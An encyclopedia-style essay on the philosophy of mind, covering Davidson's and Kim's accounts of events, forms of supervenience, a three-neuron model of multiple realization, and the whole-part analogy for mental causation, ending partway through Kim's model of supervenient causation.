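# Supervenience of mental events on physical events and the whole-part analogy for mental causation

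## Mental events, physical events and causes

Mental causation occurs when a thought, feeling, decision or other mental event causes something. It is common in daily life. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), someone sprains an ankle, and the pain causes her to go to the freezer for an ice pack. Our ideas of responsibility depend partly on cases like this. If nothing in her mind helped cause what her body did, it would be hard to say that she did anything.

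A physiologist can explain the same events without mentioning the pain. Damaged tissue excites nerves in the leg, those nerves excite cells in the spinal cord and brain, activity in the brain sets off other nerves, muscles shorten, and the freezer door opens. Each step seems to have an earlier physical step that is enough to cause it, which raises the question of what the pain did.

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked René Descartes, who took the mind to be an immaterial soul, how such a thing could move a body it cannot touch. Few philosophers now believe in souls, but a similar puzzle remains. Many philosophers hold that nothing mental can change unless something physical changes, which they call supervenience. If a pain depends on the brain in this way from moment to moment, there seems to be little left for the pain itself to cause. One response is to compare the mind to a whole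 and the events in the brain to its parts. A wheel consists of molecules, yet a rolling wheel can crush a flower, and perhaps a pain is related to the firing of neurons in roughly the same way. Whether the comparison helps depends on what events and causation are, and philosophers disagree about both.

### Two accounts of events

An event is something that happens once, at a particular time, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 or a twinge in someone's ankle at ten past four. Philosophers usually count steady conditions as events too, such as an apple's weighing 100 grams. A property, by contrast, can recur, as when a pumpkin and a squash are both orange or two people are both in pain.

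Mental events are feelings, perceptions, decisions and the like. Physical events are those one can describe in purely physical terms, such as neurons firing or stars colliding. These definitions are hard to make precise. In *Mental Events* (1970), Donald Davidson proposed that an event is mental if some description of it makes essential use of a verb like "believe", "intend" or "notice". He noted that even a collision of two distant stars meets this criterion, since one can describe it as the collision that took place just when Jones noticed a pencil rolling across a desk. He accepted this result because he was arguing that mental events are physical events, and counting some extra physical events as mental does not weaken that thesis.

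Davidson thought of an event as an individual that, like a person, can have many descriptions. "The death of Scott" and "the death of the author of *Waverley*" pick out the same death. Similarly, "her pain" and a very long description of neurons might pick out the same event. Causation holds between events "no matter how described", in Davidson's phrase, whereas laws connect events only under particular descriptions.

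From this he built an argument that mental events are physical. Suppose a mental event *m* causes a physical event *p*. Davidson assumed that wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair under some description. He also argued that no strict law contains mental terms, because we ascribe beliefs and desires by trying to make a person come out rational overall, a standard that has no place in physics. The law covering *m* and *p* must therefore be physical, so *m* has a physical description and is a physical event. Davidson acknowledged that two of his three premises, that mental events cause physical ones and that causes need laws, were assumptions, and that his argument for the third fell short of proof. Anyone who accepts all three can say that the pain sent her to the freezer for the ice pack because it was one of the neural events in the physiologist's account.

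Jaegwon Kim thought of events differently, and his account does not allow the answer to come so cheaply. For Kim an event is an object's having a property at a time. Write [*x*, *P*, *t*] for the event of object *x* having property *P* at time *t*. Two conditions then govern events:

- *Existence:* [*x*, *P*, *t*] exists just in case *x* has *P* at *t*.
- *Identity:* [*x*, *P*, *t*] = [*y*, *Q*, *t′*] just in case *x* = *y*, *P* = *Q* and *t* = *t′*.

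Under Kim's identity condition, if being in pain and having certain neurons firing are different properties, then the pain of the woman with the ankle and the firing of her neurons are two events, even if they start and stop together and nobody could ever have one without the other. An event can have further properties (her pain may be sudden, or badly timed), but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on events, Kim holds that, of its properties, only the constitutive one determines which event it is. Davidson recognized that, on Kim's terms, nobody can identify a pain with a brain event without also accepting a general correlation between pains and brain events of that kind. He wanted to accept the identity without the correlation.

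Both accounts have awkward results. Thomas Kroedel (2019), in *Theories of the Mind and Theories of Causation*, objects to a coarse view of events that W. V. O. Quine held and Davidson later adopted, on which events that fill the same region of space and time are one event. Suppose a metal sphere rotates while an outside source heats it. The rotation and the heating fill the same region, so the coarse view makes them a single event. If the rotation turns a hat placed on the sphere, the coarse view implies that the heating turns the hat too. Kim's account keeps the rotation and the heating apart, but it produces a large number of events. Jonathan Bennett, in *What Events Are* (2002), objects that when one sparrow falls irregularly all the way to the ground, Kim must count an irregular fall, a fall to the ground and several other falls. Kroedel finds this acceptable. A leisurely stroll might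 leave someone refreshed when a stroll as such would not, which is some reason to count two events.

The sparrow example seems the smaller problem, since a long list of overlapping events is less serious than a false claim about what turned the hat. But the choice between Davidson's and Kim's accounts of events also changes the puzzle about pain. If Davidson is right, the trip to the freezer had one cause, and the puzzle is which of its properties mattered. If Kim is right, and pain is a different property from neural firing, there were two events, and the puzzle is how both could cause one movement.

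### Causes and the properties that matter

An event can cause an effect even though some of the event's properties are irrelevant to that effect. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. The word she sang had a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if the word had meant something else, or nothing. Her singing caused the glass to shatter because of its pitch, not its meaning.

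The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives more everyday examples of causal relevance. A man slips on a banana peel because it is slippery, not because it is yellow. Alice's loud sneeze gives Bob a cold. The loud noise and the spray of virus are one event, so it is true, if odd, to say that the loud noise gave Bob a cold, but its loudness was irrelevant. A property can also be relevant to one feature of an effect and not another. When a square paperweight drops into soft clay, its shape explains the outline of the dent and its mass explains the depth.

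If Davidson is right, the pain was a neural event and it caused the reach for the ice. But it may have done so because it hurt, or only because of its electrical and chemical properties. If the hurting is like the meaning of the soprano's song, the pain was a cause, but its being a pain made no difference. Critics made this charge against Davidson. He held that causation requires strict laws and that all strict laws are physical, so it seems that only an event's physical properties affect what it causes.

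Davidson replied in 1993 that events cause other events, but not in virtue of their properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for him, asking whether an event had its effect as something mental or as something physical makes no more sense than asking whether it had that effect as described in English or as described in German. This reply is consistent but unsatisfying, because the soprano's pitch plainly matters to the shattering in a way that the meaning of her words does not. Davidson could say that this is a difference in explanation, since the pitch belongs in an explanation of the shattering and the meaning does not. But we can then ask whether the hurting belongs in the explanation of the reach, or whether it could be left out without losing anything.

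As a rough test, a property is relevant to an effect if the effect would not have happened without it, and if it does not merely accompany another property that causes the effect. The second condition rules out cases like smoke. Suppose a fire gives off heat and smoke and melts some wax. Without the smoke there would most likely have been no fire and no melting, yet the smoke did not melt the wax. Her pain easily meets the first condition, because without it she would have stayed on the sofa. The second is harder to establish because neural activity always accompanies pain, so someone has to show that the hurting is more like the heat than the smoke.

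Kim's account builds the property into the event. The pain just is her having that property at that time, so there is no further question of which property it acted through. Kroedel counts this in the account's favour. Philosophers who keep one coarse event need a second causal relation, "causing *as* mental" or "causing *as* physical", and must then explain again how the event caused the reach in both ways without causing it twice.

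### Production and dependence

Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that the word "cause" covers two relations that usually occur together. An event *e* *depends* on a distinct event *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. An event *c* *produces* *e* if *c* helps to generate *e* through a process that runs from *c* to *e* without gaps in space or time.

Production and dependence do not always occur together. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. In a second case, Suzy is flying a bomber with Billy as her escort. Hundreds of miles from her route, he shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's pulling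 the trigger, yet no process leads from his gun to the target or to her plane. Hall calls this structure double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

Hall thinks that our judgments about Billy involve two causal relations, and not merely shaky intuitions, because the principles we use for causes conflict if there is only one. One of these principles is that a cause of a cause is a cause. But the enemy pilot's alarm clock got him up that morning. Without it he would not have been there for Billy to shoot, and without the shot there would have been no bombing. If we chain these dependences together, the enemy's own alarm clock helped to cause the bombing. Hall's two relations are production, which chains in this way, and dependence, which does not.

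Some philosophers go further and require that a cause pass some physical quantity, such as energy or momentum, to its effect. Kroedel thinks this asks too much. If you kick away the rack that props up a pillar, you transfer nothing to the pillar, but you surely cause it to fall. Hall, however, allows that production seems the more "central" of the two notions. No established theory of causation settles the matter. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Max Kistler (2025) surveys the main attempts at a reductive analysis and concludes that none is complete, though some can complement each other.

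Whether the pain helps cause the person to fetch the ice pack depends largely on this choice. If dependence is enough for causation, the pain looks like a cause. If causation requires production, the physiologist's chain of nerve and muscle events seems to run from the ankle to the freezer without a gap, and it is hard to say what the pain would contribute. Kim insisted on production because he thought an agent must bring about her movements in that full sense. Barry Loewer thought dependence was enough.

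Andrew Russo, in *Kim's dilemma* (2016), applies muscle physiology to their dispute. In a resting muscle, one protein covers the sites where another, myosin, would attach and pull. A nerve signal leads to the uncovering of those sites, and fuel already in the muscle supplies the energy for the pull. This is double prevention, as in the case of Billy and the fighter. So if causes must produce their effects, mental events do not cause bodily movements, and Kim has to give up either mental causation or the demand for production. A defender of Kim might answer that the shifting of the blocking protein is itself a positive event. Russo grants that it has many of the marks of a causal link, but it remains an open question whether it transfers anything to the myosin, as a transfer theorist would require. The argument does not show that the hurting itself did anything. But it applies to firing neurons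 as much as to pains, and production starts to seem a strange standard for minds if nerves cannot meet it either.

### Four positions on mind and body

Dualists hold that mental properties are distinct from physical properties and that no physical property strictly guarantees a mental one, so someone with neurons exactly like hers might in principle have felt nothing. Reductive physicalists hold that every mental property is a physical property, so that being in pain might be the same thing as having certain neurons fire. Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental properties depend wholly on physical properties but are not identical to them, so an octopus with very different nerves can also be in pain. Epiphenomenalists hold that mental events have physical causes but no physical effects, so her pain did not cause her trip to the freezer.

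Some dualists accept epiphenomenalism to avoid having anything non-physical interfere with the brain. Reductive physicalists don't need it, because they take the pain to be the firing of neurons, so whatever the firing caused, the pain caused. Non-reductive physicalists are in the most difficult position. They want to say that the pain is distinct from the firing and helped cause the person to open the freezer, but also that the pain depends on the firing so completely that the firing could not have occurred without it. Philosophers have had to take some care in stating that last condition.

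## What supervenience says, and why no mental change comes without a physical one

In philosophy, one family of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. In ordinary English, the word means to come after, as a fever may supervene on an injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the philosophical sense with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because these supervene on the molecules. Authorship and auction price do not, since El Greco did not paint the copy and it will sell for much less.

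### Davidson's two claims

Donald Davidson introduced the word "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in *Mental Events*. He claimed that no two events can be alike in every physical respect but differ in some mental respect, and that an object cannot alter "in some mental respect without altering in some physical ...".

These claims are not equivalent. Suppose Ann and Ben have brains that are exactly alike, but whenever a certain group of neurons fires, Ann feels a pain and Ben feels an itch. Neither ever changes mentally without changing physically, so they satisfy the claim about change. But they violate the claim about pairs of events, because Ann's pain and Ben's itch are physically alike. If the claim about pairs also covers one person at two different times, it implies the claim about change.

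Davidson's anomalous monism holds that mental events are physical events, although no strict law covers them under their mental descriptions. That theory alone would allow people's beliefs to vary regardless of the physical properties of their brains. Supervenience rules this out, and Davidson thought it did so without reducing mental properties to physical ones. One of his two comparisons was with moral properties. He held that they depend on descriptive properties, yet that there is good reason to think nobody can define them in descriptive terms.

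Davidson also compared the mental with truth in a formal language that can express a certain amount of mathematics. Two sentences with the same spelling cannot differ in truth, so truth supervenes on spelling. But Alfred Tarski had proved that no description of spelling, however complex, fits all and only the true sentences. Davidson warned against taking this comparison too far. He had no such proof about the mind, and he allowed that some long and uninstructive list of physical conditions might happen to match a mental term exactly, but he denied that the match could be a law.

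Davidson never argued for supervenience, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience* suggests an argument on his behalf. We can predict from a man's reasons that he will open his umbrella, and in principle we could use physics to predict the same event under another description. Such predictions agree countless times a day, and every agreement would be a coincidence if mental and physical properties were unrelated. This is a good reason to expect some systematic connection, though one with occasional exceptions would explain the agreement nearly as well.

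### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Everything in Davidson's sentence depends on the word "cannot". Philosophers usually spell it out with possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Let *A* be the family of properties that supervenes and *B* the base. Three forms of supervenience have had the most discussion:

- *Weak:* within any one possible world, individuals alike in all their *B*-properties are alike in all their *A*-properties.
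- *Strong:* individuals alike in all their *B*-properties are alike in all their *A*-properties, even if they belong to different worlds.
- *Global:* worlds with the same overall pattern of *B*-properties have the same overall pattern of *A*-properties.

Strong supervenience implies the other two, but weak supervenience does not imply strong. For example, having asserted something true supervenes weakly on what one has asserted, because if two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same things, either both have asserted something true or neither has. It does not supervene strongly, because two people in different worlds could each assert only that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and if he won in just one of those worlds, only one of them would have asserted something true. It does not supervene globally either, since two worlds could contain all the same assertions but differ in whether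 he won.

Global supervenience can also hold where strong supervenience fails. In an example with the same structure as one Paull and Sider published in 1992, the only base properties are being a lump of gold and being a lump of lead. A lump of gold is *accompanied* if its world also contains some lead. The distribution of gold and lead in a world determines which lumps are accompanied, so global supervenience holds. But a lump of gold in a world with lead has the same base properties as one in a world without lead, and only the first is accompanied, so strong supervenience fails.

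Both examples rely on properties that concern more than the individual that has them. For intrinsic properties, which concern only what a thing is like in itself, the three forms may well coincide. Mark Moyer argues along these lines in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* (2008), assuming that for any two individuals in different worlds, some third world contains exact duplicates of both. If two people in different worlds were physically alike but differed in some intrinsic mental property, their duplicates would differ in the same way within a single world, so weak supervenience would fail along with strong.

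A loose reading of "same overall pattern" in global supervenience allows a physical duplicate of our world in which Taylor Swift and Peter Singer have exchanged mental lives. A stricter version rules this out by requiring that any pairing of two worlds' inhabitants that matches their physical properties also match their mental properties. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, concludes that this strict version is the most advantageous notion of supervenience we have.

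Jaegwon Kim pointed out a different weakness in global supervenience. A world exactly like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in Saturn's rings is not a physical duplicate of ours, so global supervenience allows it to contain no minds at all. Strong supervenience avoids this result but has a similar problem with individuals. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, Carla and Marla are physically alike except that Marla has one more electron in a toenail. Since they are not exactly alike, strong supervenience allows their mental lives to be entirely different. The natural remedy is to leave irrelevant physical details, such as the extra electron, out of the base. For this purpose, Kim defined a minimal base as a physical property that is enough for the mental property and has no part that would be enough on its own.

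### From supervenience to "no change"

The claim about change follows from supervenience. *B*(*t*) is the state of a person's base at time *t*, and *M*(*t*) is her mental state at that time.

1. By supervenience, if *B*(*t*₁) = *B*(*t*₂), then *M*(*t*₁) = *M*(*t*₂).
2. Each base state therefore goes with exactly one mental state. A rule that assigns exactly one output to each input is a function, so there is a function *f* such that *M*(*t*) = *f*(*B*(*t*)) at every time *t*.
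3. Suppose her mental state changes, so that *M*(*t*₁) ≠ *M*(*t*₂). Then *f*(*B*(*t*₁)) ≠ *f*(*B*(*t*₂)).
4. A function cannot have two values for the same argument. So *B*(*t*₁) ≠ *B*(*t*₂), and her base has changed too.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) shows that "*Y* supervenes on *X*" and "*Y* functionally depends on *X*" are the same condition, since each rules out one value of *X* occurring with two values of *Y*. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt that the physical base fixes the mental state. That claim would be false, for instance, if the base fixed only the probability of a mental state, because the same neural activity could then occur with pain on Monday and without it on Tuesday.

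Weak supervenience is enough for this derivation, because the person at *t*₁ and the person at *t*₂ belong to the same world. But it has to cover comparisons between different times, which the usual definitions leave out for simplicity. Suppose that at midnight, everywhere in the world, the neural activity that used to accompany pain began to accompany itching. People with the same neural activity at the same time would still feel the same thing, but at midnight everyone in pain would begin to itch without changing physically.

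We need strong supervenience for claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Weak supervenience lets the function *f* differ between worlds, while strong supervenience requires the same *f* in all of them. For example, we might say that if the woman with the sprained ankle had not been in pain, her neurons would have been in a different state. Weak supervenience can't guarantee this, because it allows another world where her neurons are in the same state but she feels no pain. Many causal claims also compare the actual world with others.

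Global supervenience is not much help with either question. It compares whole worlds, including their histories, rather than one world at two times. Even if we apply it to the state of the universe at each moment, it guarantees only that a mental change comes with a physical change somewhere, perhaps far from the person whose mind changed.

### Three neurons

Suppose a system has three neurons, each either on (1) or off (0). In the state 110, neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. The system is in a higher-level state, M, whenever at least two of its neurons are on.

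| Base states | Neurons on | Does M hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | No |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | No |
| 110, 101, 011 | 2 | Yes |
| 111 | 3 | Yes |

Four of the eight base states realize M. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and many of them take the octopus, whose nerves are very different from ours, as evidence that different physical states can realize pain too.

If one neuron switches at a time, any of the three neurons can switch in any of the eight states, which gives 8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 12 possible switches when a switch and its reverse count as one. M changes only when the number of active neurons changes between one and two. In each of the three states with two active neurons, switching off either active neuron removes M, so six switches change M. Of the six that don't, three connect 000 with the states that have one active neuron, and three connect 111 with the states that have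 two. M therefore never changes unless a neuron switches, although a neuron can switch without changing M.

The three-neuron example also helps with a dispute about whether Davidson's views are consistent. Kim argued that strong supervenience would commit Davidson to strict laws connecting the physical with the mental, but there are no such laws according to anomalous monism. Davidson replied that he meant only weak supervenience. In 1993 he added that the physical change that accompanies a change in a mental property can differ between events. For example, M can start when neuron 1 switches on or when neuron 3 does.

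But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* objects that this only gives us more laws. M always holds in state 110, always holds in 101, and so on, which makes four exceptionless generalizations, and Davidson wanted none. Davidson also suggested that correlations between the mental and the physical hold only when other things are equal. That would remove the conflict with anomalous monism, but if the correlations have exceptions, so does the first step of the derivation, and a mental change might sometimes come without a physical one.

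Davidson has a stronger case when he denies that strict laws lead from one mental state to the next. Suppose the laws governing the neurons take 110 to 111, and 011 to 000. M holds at the start in both cases, but afterwards in only one. Someone who knew only that M held could not predict whether it would last, even though the neurons follow strict laws. Hemmo and Shenker, in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, attribute the freedom of the mental in Davidson's theory to multiple realization. They also argue that a fully reductive theory could allow the same freedom. The three-neuron example supports them, since M is unpredictable in this way even though it is nothing more than having at least two neurons on.

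Whether multiple realization rules out reduction is a separate dispute. Kim once argued that it does not, because we can list all the complete base states in which the higher-level property is present and join them with "or". M then amounts to being in 110 or 101 or 011 or 111, which describes it in terms of neurons alone. Critics reply that joining unlike properties with "or" need not produce a genuine property.

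The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* recounts Hilary Putnam's example of a peg, which suggests that the higher-level description can still be the better one. A square peg five inches on a side will not go through a round hole five inches across. Its size and shape explain why, but Putnam thought the positions of its atoms do not, since they could have been very different and the peg would still have stuck. David Lewis took the opposite view of a picture made of a million light and dark pixels, arguing that the picture supervenes on the pixels and therefore reduces to them.

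Putnam and Lewis may both be right, because a peg's shape can be the best explanation of why it sticks without being anything over and above the arrangement of its atoms. We know exactly why M supervenes, too, because we defined it in terms of neurons, but nobody has a definition of that kind for pain.

### Thoughts that depend on surroundings

Some mental states seem to depend on more than the brain. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is not H₂O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could be alike inside (if we ignore the water in their bodies), but she thinks about water and her double thinks about something else. In a similar example from Tyler Burge, a community also uses the word "arthritis" for conditions outside the joints, so someone there who is internally just like one of us would express a different thought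 with it. Philosophers use the term "wide content" for content that depends on a thinker's surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that Putnam's example was about the meanings of words, and that applying it to thoughts takes a further step.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example that does not involve language. A hallucination and an accurate perception could have the same neural basis, so the brain alone does not determine which of them someone is having. To turn this into a case of change, suppose a woman is looking at a lemon. A friend takes it away, and at the same instant a device begins to stimulate her eyes just as the lemon did. Her brain carries on as before, but she has stopped seeing a lemon and started hallucinating one. If seeing is a mental state, her mental state has changed without a change in her brain.

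Cases like this refute the claim that every mental state supervenes on the brain, but not the claim that it supervenes on the physical, because the lemon's movement is a physical change. If *N*(*t*) is the state of her brain and *E*(*t*) covers the relevant facts about her surroundings and history, we can write *M*(*t*) = *f*(*N*(*t*), *E*(*t*)). A mental change then requires a change in *N* or in *E*.

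Kim noted that strong supervenience can accommodate wide content if the base includes a person's relations to things outside her. But the base should not include every physical fact about her world, because strong supervenience would then collapse into global supervenience, and the molecule near Saturn would matter again. Terence Horgan proposed using regions of space as the base, each just large enough to include whatever the thought depends on.

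Widening the base preserves supervenience but makes mental causation harder to explain. If the woman reaches for the lemon, the signals to her muscles come from her brain, and they would be the same whether she was seeing a lemon or hallucinating one. It is hard to see how the part of the base outside her head could affect the start of her reach. This is less of a problem for pain, because pain does not seem to depend on surroundings in the same way.

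### Dualists who accept supervenience

Dualists who hold that laws of nature tie pains to neural activity can accept nearly everything so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this tie to the Wiedemann–Franz law, which links a metal's electrical and thermal conductivity so that no difference in one comes without a difference in the other. But if that law could have been otherwise, metals could have differed in one conductivity without differing in the other.

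David Chalmers takes a similar view of consciousness. He thinks there could have been zombies, creatures physically just like conscious people but without experience, although the actual laws of nature rule them out. On his view, "no mental change without a physical change" holds in every world that has our laws. The derivation therefore gives physicalists no advantage over dualists like Chalmers.

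Physicalists mean something stronger by "cannot". They hold that the physical facts guarantee the mental facts whatever further laws might have linked them. Philosophers call this kind of guarantee metaphysical necessity. The claim needs qualifying, since many physicalists admit that a world could have had all our physical facts and some ghosts as well. Frank Jackson therefore considers only *minimal* physical duplicates of our world, which copy its physical facts and add nothing those facts do not require. Physicalism is then the thesis that any minimal physical duplicate of our world duplicates it in every respect.

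### Supervenience in ethics

The idea is older in ethics than in the philosophy of mind. In 1922 G. E. Moore wrote that two exactly similar things cannot differ in intrinsic value. R. M. Hare made a similar point in 1952 and called it supervenience. In his example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, we cannot say that St Francis was a good man and also that another man might have behaved exactly as he did, in exactly the same circumstances, without being good.

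Ethics has a "no change" claim too, that an act cannot stop being right while everything else about it stays the same. But Hare based his claim on what it makes sense to say with the word "good", not on a law of nature or a fact about what goodness consists of. The same pattern of covariation can therefore have different explanations in ethics, metals and minds.

Hare later said that he had meant only weak supervenience, as Davidson did about the mind. Simon Blackburn asked why, if someone exactly like St Francis could be wicked in another world, the good man and the wicked one couldn't live in the same world. The answer is easy for true assertions, because if two speakers in the same world assert the same thing, it is either true for both or false for both. Davidson needs an equally good answer for minds, and it is not clear what it would be.

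### What supervenience leaves open

Supervenience does not settle whether pains are neural events. If being in pain just is having certain neurons fire, supervenience follows, because every family of properties supervenes on itself. It also holds if the two are distinct but laws of nature connect them.

Supervenience also does not guarantee that one thing depends on the other. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each depend on the other. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because arithmetic cannot differ at all and so cannot differ without a difference in Sara's clothes. Examples like these have persuaded most philosophers that supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. Many now prefer to speak of *grounding*, the relation between two facts when one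 holds in virtue of the other, although Jessica Wilson and others have criticized that notion too.

Supervenience also leaves open whether the base causes what supervenes on it. The "no change" claim holds either way, because its derivation relates a base state to a mental state at the same time and assumes nothing about how the two are connected. It would be odd to say that having neurons 1 and 2 on *causes* M, because M consists in having at least two neurons on. A dualist, though, may well say that neural activity causes pain.

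Kim, who did as much as anyone to define the forms of supervenience, came to think the concept achieves rather little. In 1993 he complained that a supervenience claim leaves open what kind of dependence is involved and why the covariation holds. The dependence might be causal, resemble that of a whole on its parts, or come from the meanings of words. It might even be God's plan or a brute fact. By *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), he had concluded that mind–body supervenience states the mind–body problem but does not solve it. He had also begun to use supervenience as a premise in an argument that mental events have nothing left to cause.

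Metapsychology's review of *Mind in a Physical World* gives one of Kim's reasons. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever neural activity goes with pain. We would like to know why C-fibre firing goes with pain rather than tickling, and why pain goes with C-fibre firing rather than A-fibre firing. Supervenience does not explain either, because it requires only some function from neural states to mental states, and a function that paired C-fibre firing with tickling would also meet that requirement.

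The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that supervenience can still point towards an explanation once we know what kind of necessity it involves. For example, if the laws of physics alone guarantee the mental facts, they explain the covariation, and we need no separate laws linking mind and body. This is fair, but philosophers disagree about the kind of necessity partly because they disagree about what explains the covariation, so the reply helps less than it might. Of the explanations on Kim's list, the comparison with wholes and parts looks the most promising for mental causation, since we ordinarily accept that the rolling wheel crushes the flower.

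## Comparing mind and brain to a whole and its parts

Set out in steps, the argument from wholes and parts to minds is this:

1. The features of a whole supervene on the features and arrangement of its parts.
2. Wholes cause things by having those features. The wheel crushes the flower by being heavy and rolling over it.
3. So a feature can supervene on other features and still have effects.
4. Mental events supervene on physical events.
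5. So supervenience does not, by itself, prevent mental events from having effects.

One good example is enough to establish step 3, and step 5 then follows without assuming that minds resemble wheels. But step 5 is a weak conclusion. It establishes only that pain's dependence on neurons doesn't prevent it from having effects, not that it has any. To conclude that the pain caused the woman to go to the freezer, we need a further premise, that pains depend on neurons in whatever way allows wheels to have effects while depending on molecules. This premise requires a real likeness between the two cases, because not every kind of dependence allows this. Smoke, for example, depends on fire but doesn't melt the wax that the fire melts.

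Philosophers call step 1 *mereological supervenience*, from the Greek word for "part". *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties* (Gozzano, 2008) quotes Jaegwon Kim's statement of it, that the properties of wholes are "fixed by properties and relations that characterize their parts". *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (Demeter, 2002) gives a more exact version. For any large-scale property *F* of a thing, there is a set of combinations of properties of its parts such that, by the laws of nature, anything with one of those combinations has *F*. The relations between the parts also matter. A diamond scratches glass because of how its carbon atoms are bonded, and the same atoms bonded as graphite would make a soft pencil lead. The thesis is plausible only for intrinsic features, since a wheel's parts do not determine who owns it.

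Philosophers have used the comparison for several purposes, the most modest being to show that mental causation is as legitimate as any other large-scale causation. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry and the philosopher Helen Steward go further and argue that a whole can act on its own parts, so that a decision might affect the brain it depends on. Other philosophers, such as Douglas Ehring, apply the idea of part and whole to properties themselves. On the related "subset view", a mental property has some but not all of the causal powers of its physical base, and *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties* points out that a proper subset of something is not identical with it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

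### Kim's model of supervenient causation

Kim developed the modest version in *Epiphenomenal and supervenient causation* (1984, reprinted 1993). He began with the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God creates the world afresh at every moment, so that the table in front of you has no causal connection with the table of a moment ago. Edwards compared this to an image in a mirror, which seems to persist although new rays of light constantly replace it. If a ball rolls past the mirror, the ball and the light produce all the images, though each image may seem to produce the next. Kim called this *epiphenomenal causation*, an apparent causal relation between two events that reflects a real underlying causal process.

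He proposed that large-scale causation also depends on an underlying process. In Demeter's statement of the model, *x*'s having *F* is a *supervenient cause* of *y*'s having *F\** if and only if:

- *x* has a property *G* that fixes *F*,
- *y* has a property *G\** that fixes *F\**, and
- there is an objective causal connection between *G* and *G\**.

If we heat a gas in a sealed, rigid box from 300 to 330 kelvin, its pressure rises by a tenth, and we naturally say that the rise in temperature caused the rise in pressure. We can use elementary physics to work out what the molecules are doing.

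Suppose the box is a cube with sides of length *L*, and it holds *N* molecules of mass *m*. A molecule that moves straight at one wall with speed *v* bounces back, and in doing so delivers momentum 2*mv* to the wall. It then travels to the far wall and back, a distance of 2*L*, so it hits the first wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds. Its average force on the wall is 2*mv* divided by 2*L*/*v*, which is *mv*²/*L*. To find the pressure, we add up the forces from all the molecules (counting only the part of each molecule's speed that is towards or away from the wall) and divide by the wall's area, *L*²:

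*P* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩/*V*

Here *V* is the volume of the box and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of *v*² over all the molecules. In a simple gas such as helium, the temperature *T* depends on the same average, because *m*⟨*v*²⟩ = *kT*, where *k* is a constant of nature. So *P* = *NkT*/*V*. When *T* goes up by 10 per cent, typical speeds go up by about 5 per cent. The molecules then hit the wall about 5 per cent harder and 5 per cent more often, so the pressure rises by about 10 per cent (1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.10).

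In Kim's model, *F* is the gas having a temperature of 330 kelvin, and *G* is the motion of its molecules at that time. *F\** is the pressure on the walls over the next moment, and *G\** is the series of molecular impacts on the walls during that moment. The motion fixes the temperature, the impacts fix the pressure, and the motion causes the impacts. The temperature is therefore a supervenient cause of the pressure. The slight delay before the impacts matters because the equation alone relates temperature and pressure at a single time, which doesn't establish which causes which.

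Kim called this kind of causation epiphenomenal because the temperature has its effect only through the molecules. Merricks (1995), in *Critical Notice of Jaegwon Kim's Supervenience and Mind*, quotes Kim's view that causal relations between large-scale events must hold "in virtue of" causal relations at a more basic level. Kim thought that any exceptions, which would be "causal danglers", would embarrass a physicalist. But he regarded the temperature's effect as real. One mirror image has no effect on the next, since both are effects of something else. The temperature is not a by-product of the molecules' motion in that way, and the pressure does rise because the gas is hotter.

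Kim suggested that mental causation works similarly. The woman's pain supervenes on a neural state, the neural state causes her muscles to contract, and so the pain is a supervenient cause of her trip to the freezer. In 1984 he was content with this result, which gives a pain the same causal status as the temperature of a gas.

### Why Kim came to think the model too weak

The definition is easy to satisfy. The molecular state that fixes the temperature also fixes whether the left half of the box contains an odd number of molecules. If *G* is that whole state, an odd number in the left half is as much a supervenient cause of the pressure as the temperature is. Kim's notion of a minimal base helps here, because whether the number is odd depends only on where the molecules are, not on how fast they move.

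A harder case is a kind of fire that, by a law of nature, gives off smoke whenever it is hot enough to melt wax. The hot fire fixes the presence of the smoke and melts the wax, so the smoke counts as a supervenient cause of the melting. A dualist who thinks that pains are idle by-products of neural activity, tied to it by law, could likewise agree that pains are supervenient causes. Because an epiphenomenalist can accept this definition, it does not capture the kind of mental causation that the rest of us wanted.

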